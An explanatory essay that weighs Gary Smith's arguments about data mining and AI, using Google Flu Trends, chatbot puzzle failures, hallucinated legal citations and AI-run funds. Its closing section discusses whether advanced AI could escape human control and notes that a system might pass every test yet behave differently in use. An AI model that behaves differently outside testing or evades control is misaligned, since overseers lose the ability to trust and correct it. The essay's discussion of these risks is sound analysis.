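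Cabrera, a philosopher, agrees with Smith and Cordes "by and large" but finds gaps in their argument. They treat causal knowledge as essential to prediction without saying what causation is, or how to tell a lawlike regularity from one that merely happens to be true. He also thinks they assume, without much justification, that predicting new data counts for more than explaining old data. Some philosophers reject that assumption, and on some accounts of scientific reasoning a hypothesis gains support by explaining what people have already observed. GFT is a difficult case for Smith and Cordes on this point, since it predicted a full new season very well before it failed.

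## The lessons Smith draws for AI

Smith draws four lessons for artificial intelligence from his work on data mining. The first is that computers cannot tell a coincidence from a cause. The second is that predictions keep working only if a real relationship lies behind them. The third is that experts should help decide what goes into a model. The fourth is that the danger today is people trusting computers with decisions computers should not make, not computers being smarter than people. *Data mining fool's gold* uses Google Flu Trends to support the first lesson, and Smith argues for the others mainly from different cases.

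### Coincidence, cause and expert advice

Smith explains the first lesson in *AI Is Still a Delusion*, an article for Mind Matters from June 2024. He borrows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's phrase "curve fitting" to describe using statistical patterns to diagnose illnesses, pick stocks or set prison sentences. His main example is hiring software that rated visitors to a Japanese manga site as likely to be good programmers because several good programmers in its database often visited the site. The company's chief scientist agreed that the relationship was obviously not causal, but thought the correlation was strong enough to be useful. She also said that the algorithm constantly changed the variables it relied on as correlations came and went, which she considered a strength. Smith replies that causal relationships "would not come and go. They would persist and be useful."

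GFT is a counterexample to that reply. Illness does cause people to search for flu remedies, but the number of searches per sick person still changed. The best repairs to GFT also worked by refitting the model every week, which is close to what Smith objects to in the hiring software. An algorithm that keeps changing its variables may be fitting coincidences or tracking a real relationship that is changing, and only its record on new cases can show which. Smith gives little evidence about the hiring software's record. *The Core Problem with Large Language Models* (2026), which names the company as Gild, quotes a former employee who wrote that customers "really, really hate the product". That is a bad sign, but it does not measure how well the software picked programmers.

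*Illusions* (2025) has the clearest examples of the second lesson. Household income predicts spending because people who earn more tend to spend more. A student's score on one test predicts the score on another because both depend on how well the student knows the material. A study of three years of Donald Trump's tweets found a close negative relationship between how often he tweeted the word "with" and the share price of Urban Tea, a Chinese tea distributor, four days later, but there is no such reason for the two to be related. Smith is right that a coincidence like this is useless for prediction, though GFT shows that predictions based on a real relationship can fail too.

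The third lesson is that models are more likely to be reliable if expert opinion helps to specify them, as Smith concludes in *The paradox of big data*. In a 2020 interview, *New Book Outlines the Perils of Big (Meaningless) Data*, he describes a related safeguard used by some journals, which make researchers submit an analysis plan in advance. But he notes that a dishonest researcher could write the plan after searching the data.

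Having experts choose the search queries would not have changed GFT much, since all 45 of the original queries already had some connection with flu. The missing expertise was about Google's own search service and how it was changing. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (*Science*, 2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues recommended a more mechanical remedy, writing that GFT "could have largely healed itself" if Google had combined it with the CDC's older figures and kept recalibrating it. Google could have used both experts and recalibration, but the measured improvements came from recalibration.

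Smith calls the fourth lesson his "one-liner" for *The AI Delusion*, and he was still repeating it in November 2025. His examples include a British insurer that planned to set car insurance rates from Facebook posts, and Yongqianbao, a Chinese company that judged loan applicants partly by whether they kept their phones fully charged. In the 2020 interview he added that handing military operations to algorithms could be even more dangerous. GFT is a weak example of this lesson. In his passage about it, Smith names no hospital or health agency that made a bad decision because of the estimates, and GFT's developers had told people not to rely on it alone. It does show that a company can publish a model's bad estimates for two years before correcting the model.

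### From search terms to language models

Smith extends the argument to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *The Core Problem*, he describes them as data mining applied to words instead of numbers. A data-mining algorithm, he says, would work the same way if every variable's name were a random string of characters. He argues that an LLM likewise learns which words go together without knowing how any of them relate to the real world, so it cannot judge whether a statement is true, and that more data and computing power will not change this. *AI Is Still a Delusion* adds that a system that does not know what words mean cannot reason logically. Neither article mentions GFT.

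His evidence in 2024 was a simplified version of a classic puzzle. Someone has a balance scale and two coins, one slightly heavier than the other, and wants to find the heavier coin in as few weighings as possible. The answer is one, with a coin on each side. Smith put the question to three chatbots:

- ChatGPT 3.5 began correctly, with one coin on each side, but then said that if the scale balanced, the heavier coin must be "the third coin". It went on to describe a second weighing.
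- Microsoft's Copilot also invented a third coin and concluded that two weighings were necessary.
- Google's Gemini gave the right number, one, but put both coins on the same side against a known weight, which cannot reveal which coin is heavier.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest. They show that chatbots of the time could follow the form of a familiar solution even when the question no longer called for it. But ChatGPT 3.5 was already old, since OpenAI had released its stronger successor, GPT-4, more than a year earlier.

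Smith has kept testing newer models. In *Scaling Up is Not Going to Make Large Language Models Intelligent* (2025), he asked OpenAI's GPT-5 six times to explain a joke by the comedian Will Rogers, that when the "Okies" left Oklahoma for California they raised the average intelligence of both states. If O is Oklahoma's average, C is California's and M is the average of those who moved, Oklahoma's average rises only if M is below O, and California's rises only if M is above C. The joke therefore requires

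C < M < O,

so Californians must be the least intelligent group. GPT-5 got this wrong in five of its six answers. In one it set O at 95, M at 100 and C at 105, the exact reverse, which would lower both averages. This was a real failure on a well-known problem. But Smith presented it as a demonstration that scaling will not make LLMs intelligent, and a test of one model cannot show that. He would have had to compare models of different sizes.

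*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Inherently Frail and Unreliable* (2026) reports a more careful test from January 2026. Smith asked Google's Gemini 3 to draw a possum with five body parts labelled. GPT-5 had got four of the five labels wrong on the same task. Gemini labelled the parts correctly twice, though it once added a sixth. It then failed when he asked for six parts, or for a kangaroo or a rabbit instead of a possum, and one of its labels was the non-word "vibarisaie". Smith suspected that Google's staff had seen his example and trained the model to answer it. But when he repeated the original request, Gemini got that wrong too.

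Varying the question was a sensible out-of-sample test, and Smith says the last result changed how he interpreted it. He still thought LLMs do not know what words mean, but he added that the randomness of their answers makes the models hard to test. The same caution applies to his coin puzzle, because he printed only one answer from each chatbot.

By June 2026, Smith had made some concessions but had not withdrawn his main claim. In the possum article he calls extra training by subject experts a "more promising path" to useful LLMs than scaling. His example is the tax program TurboTax, which uses an LLM to word its messages but relies on experts for the calculations. In *Speculation in Large Language Models* (2026), he predicts a financial crash but writes that LLMs are "here to stay and will surely change our lives". *Are AI Developers As Smart As They Are Made Out To Be?* (2026), from the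 same month, is harsher and describes "few successes and lots of collateral damage". The business scholar Jeffrey Funk (2026) wrote in April that he and Smith were completing a book on AI.

### New problems as the test

GFT is a poor analogy for an LLM. Its formula had one input and two fitted numbers, and it depended on a signal that changed. An LLM has billions of adjustable numbers, and developers train it further on which answers are good. All those numbers could make overfitting easier, since a model might memorise problems that appear in its training text. The way to find out is to test it on something new, as Smith recommends for any data-mined model.

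A fair test of an LLM would use problems whose answers had never been published, so they could not have been in its training data. An LLM that had learned only coincidental patterns should do about as badly on these problems as Smith's simulated models with no true variables did on new data. His own experiments partly meet this standard. Replacing the possum with a kangaroo made a new question, and Gemini's failure on it is evidence that its success on the original did not carry over. But Smith writes in *The Core Problem* that he chose his examples to demonstrate that LLMs are unreliable, so they do not show how often LLMs fail on new problems in general.

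Open problems in mathematics are an even stricter test, because a model that proves an open conjecture cannot have copied the proof, since nobody had one. *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, an essay by the sociologist of science Harry Collins, is sceptical about AI in science, but its editors note in their introduction that AI is getting steadily better at mathematics and proving new conjectures. They add that OpenAI had just reported a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and that many mathematicians had criticised the claim. The argument about open conjectures does not depend on that disputed case.

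Proofs of this kind count strongly against the claim that LLMs cannot do logical reasoning. Smith could still say that the models do not understand the words they use. But he had argued that they cannot reason because they do not understand, so if they can reason, either they understand enough or reasoning does not require understanding in his sense. Either way, no one can use the claim that a model lacks understanding to predict which tasks it will fail.

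A narrower form of scepticism is easier to defend. Collins accepts that computers can make discoveries, including some that people cannot, in what he calls a closed space, where the rules are fixed or the data are already clean. His main example from science is protein folding. He is doubtful about the earlier step of agreeing on what counts as data. His example is BACON, a program that its admirers in the 1980s credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion, although it worked on data that already fitted them.

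GFT had this problem because its formula treated every flu search as the same evidence of illness, whatever the reason for the search. Well-posed math problems contain no such ambiguity, so a model's success on them does not show how well it would detect a change in what its data mean.

### Guessing and trust

Smith's warning about trust does not depend on his claim about reasoning, and it has better support. In *The Core Problem* he lists examples of AI tools giving people false information. A New York federal court sanctioned experienced lawyers whose ChatGPT-written filing cited nonexistent cases, and Air Canada lost a lawsuit after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A study of OpenAI's transcription tool Whisper found that it often added invented phrases, many of them potentially harmful, to records of doctor-patient conversations.

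But the rate varies greatly between models. In late October, Artificial Analysis had put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Smith argues that LLMs are inherently unreliable because they have no way of knowing whether what they write is true. But a model that seldom guesses when it lacks the answer must have some usable sign that it lacks it. Developers therefore seem able to reduce guessing, though many people use models in which they have not reduced it much.

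Smith (2024) argues that people who know the answer do not need to ask an LLM, while people who do not know it cannot trust what the LLM tells them. This dilemma overlooks answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, the program Lean can check every logical step of a proof written in its language, so nobody has to trust the model that produced the proof. The dilemma is more serious for the loans, insurance and home purchases Smith was writing about, where it may take years to discover that an answer was bad.

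He also gives figures on investment funds that use predictive models. By the end of 2024, according to *Illusions*, companies had launched ten funds run entirely by AI. All ten did worse than the S&P 500 stock index, averaging −1.50% a year against 8.55% for the index, and five had closed. Of 44 other funds, in which people could overrule the AI, 34 did worse than the index.

These out-of-sample results are a good reason not to invest one's savings in such a fund, but they are weaker evidence about what went wrong. Most funds run by people also trail the index over long periods, and fees and competition between traders would hurt a fund even if its patterns were real.

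### Existential risk

Smith's one-liner bears on a larger dispute over whether advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He does not seem to take that possibility very seriously. In June 2026, in *Speculation in Large Language Models*, he listed the harms of generative AI as propaganda and scams, damage to education and science, unreliable medical and psychological advice, the replacement of friendship, inequality and the "strip-mining of the planet", but did not include loss of control.

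His two main reasons for doubt are the record of failed predictions and his belief that computers do not understand the world and so are not really intelligent. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, and in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. *Failed Prophecies of the Big "AI Takeover" Come at a Cost*, a Mind Matters report on an article that Funk and Smith wrote for *Slate* in 2021, adds a more recent forecast of human-level AI by 2029. This history is a reason to distrust confident dates, but by Smith's own standard, a run of failures is only a pattern until someone explains why it should continue. His explanation is that computers lack understanding, and AI's progress in mathematics weakens that explanation.

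The flu case cannot settle the matter either way. GFT had no goals, took no actions, and could not have resisted being switched off. Its errors are not evidence of how capable later systems might become, or of whether their developers could control them. Smith also limits his claim to the present with the phrase "the real danger today", whereas most of the dispute is about systems that do not exist yet.

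GFT is a modest warning about safety testing. It closely matched the CDC's figures for a whole season that its developers had not used to fit the model, then failed when conditions changed. An AI system could likewise behave well in every test but differently in use if the tests left out the circumstances that mattered. People who worry about losing control of AI make a similar point, so the flu case gives them some support, even though Smith uses it to argue that computers are less impressive than they look.
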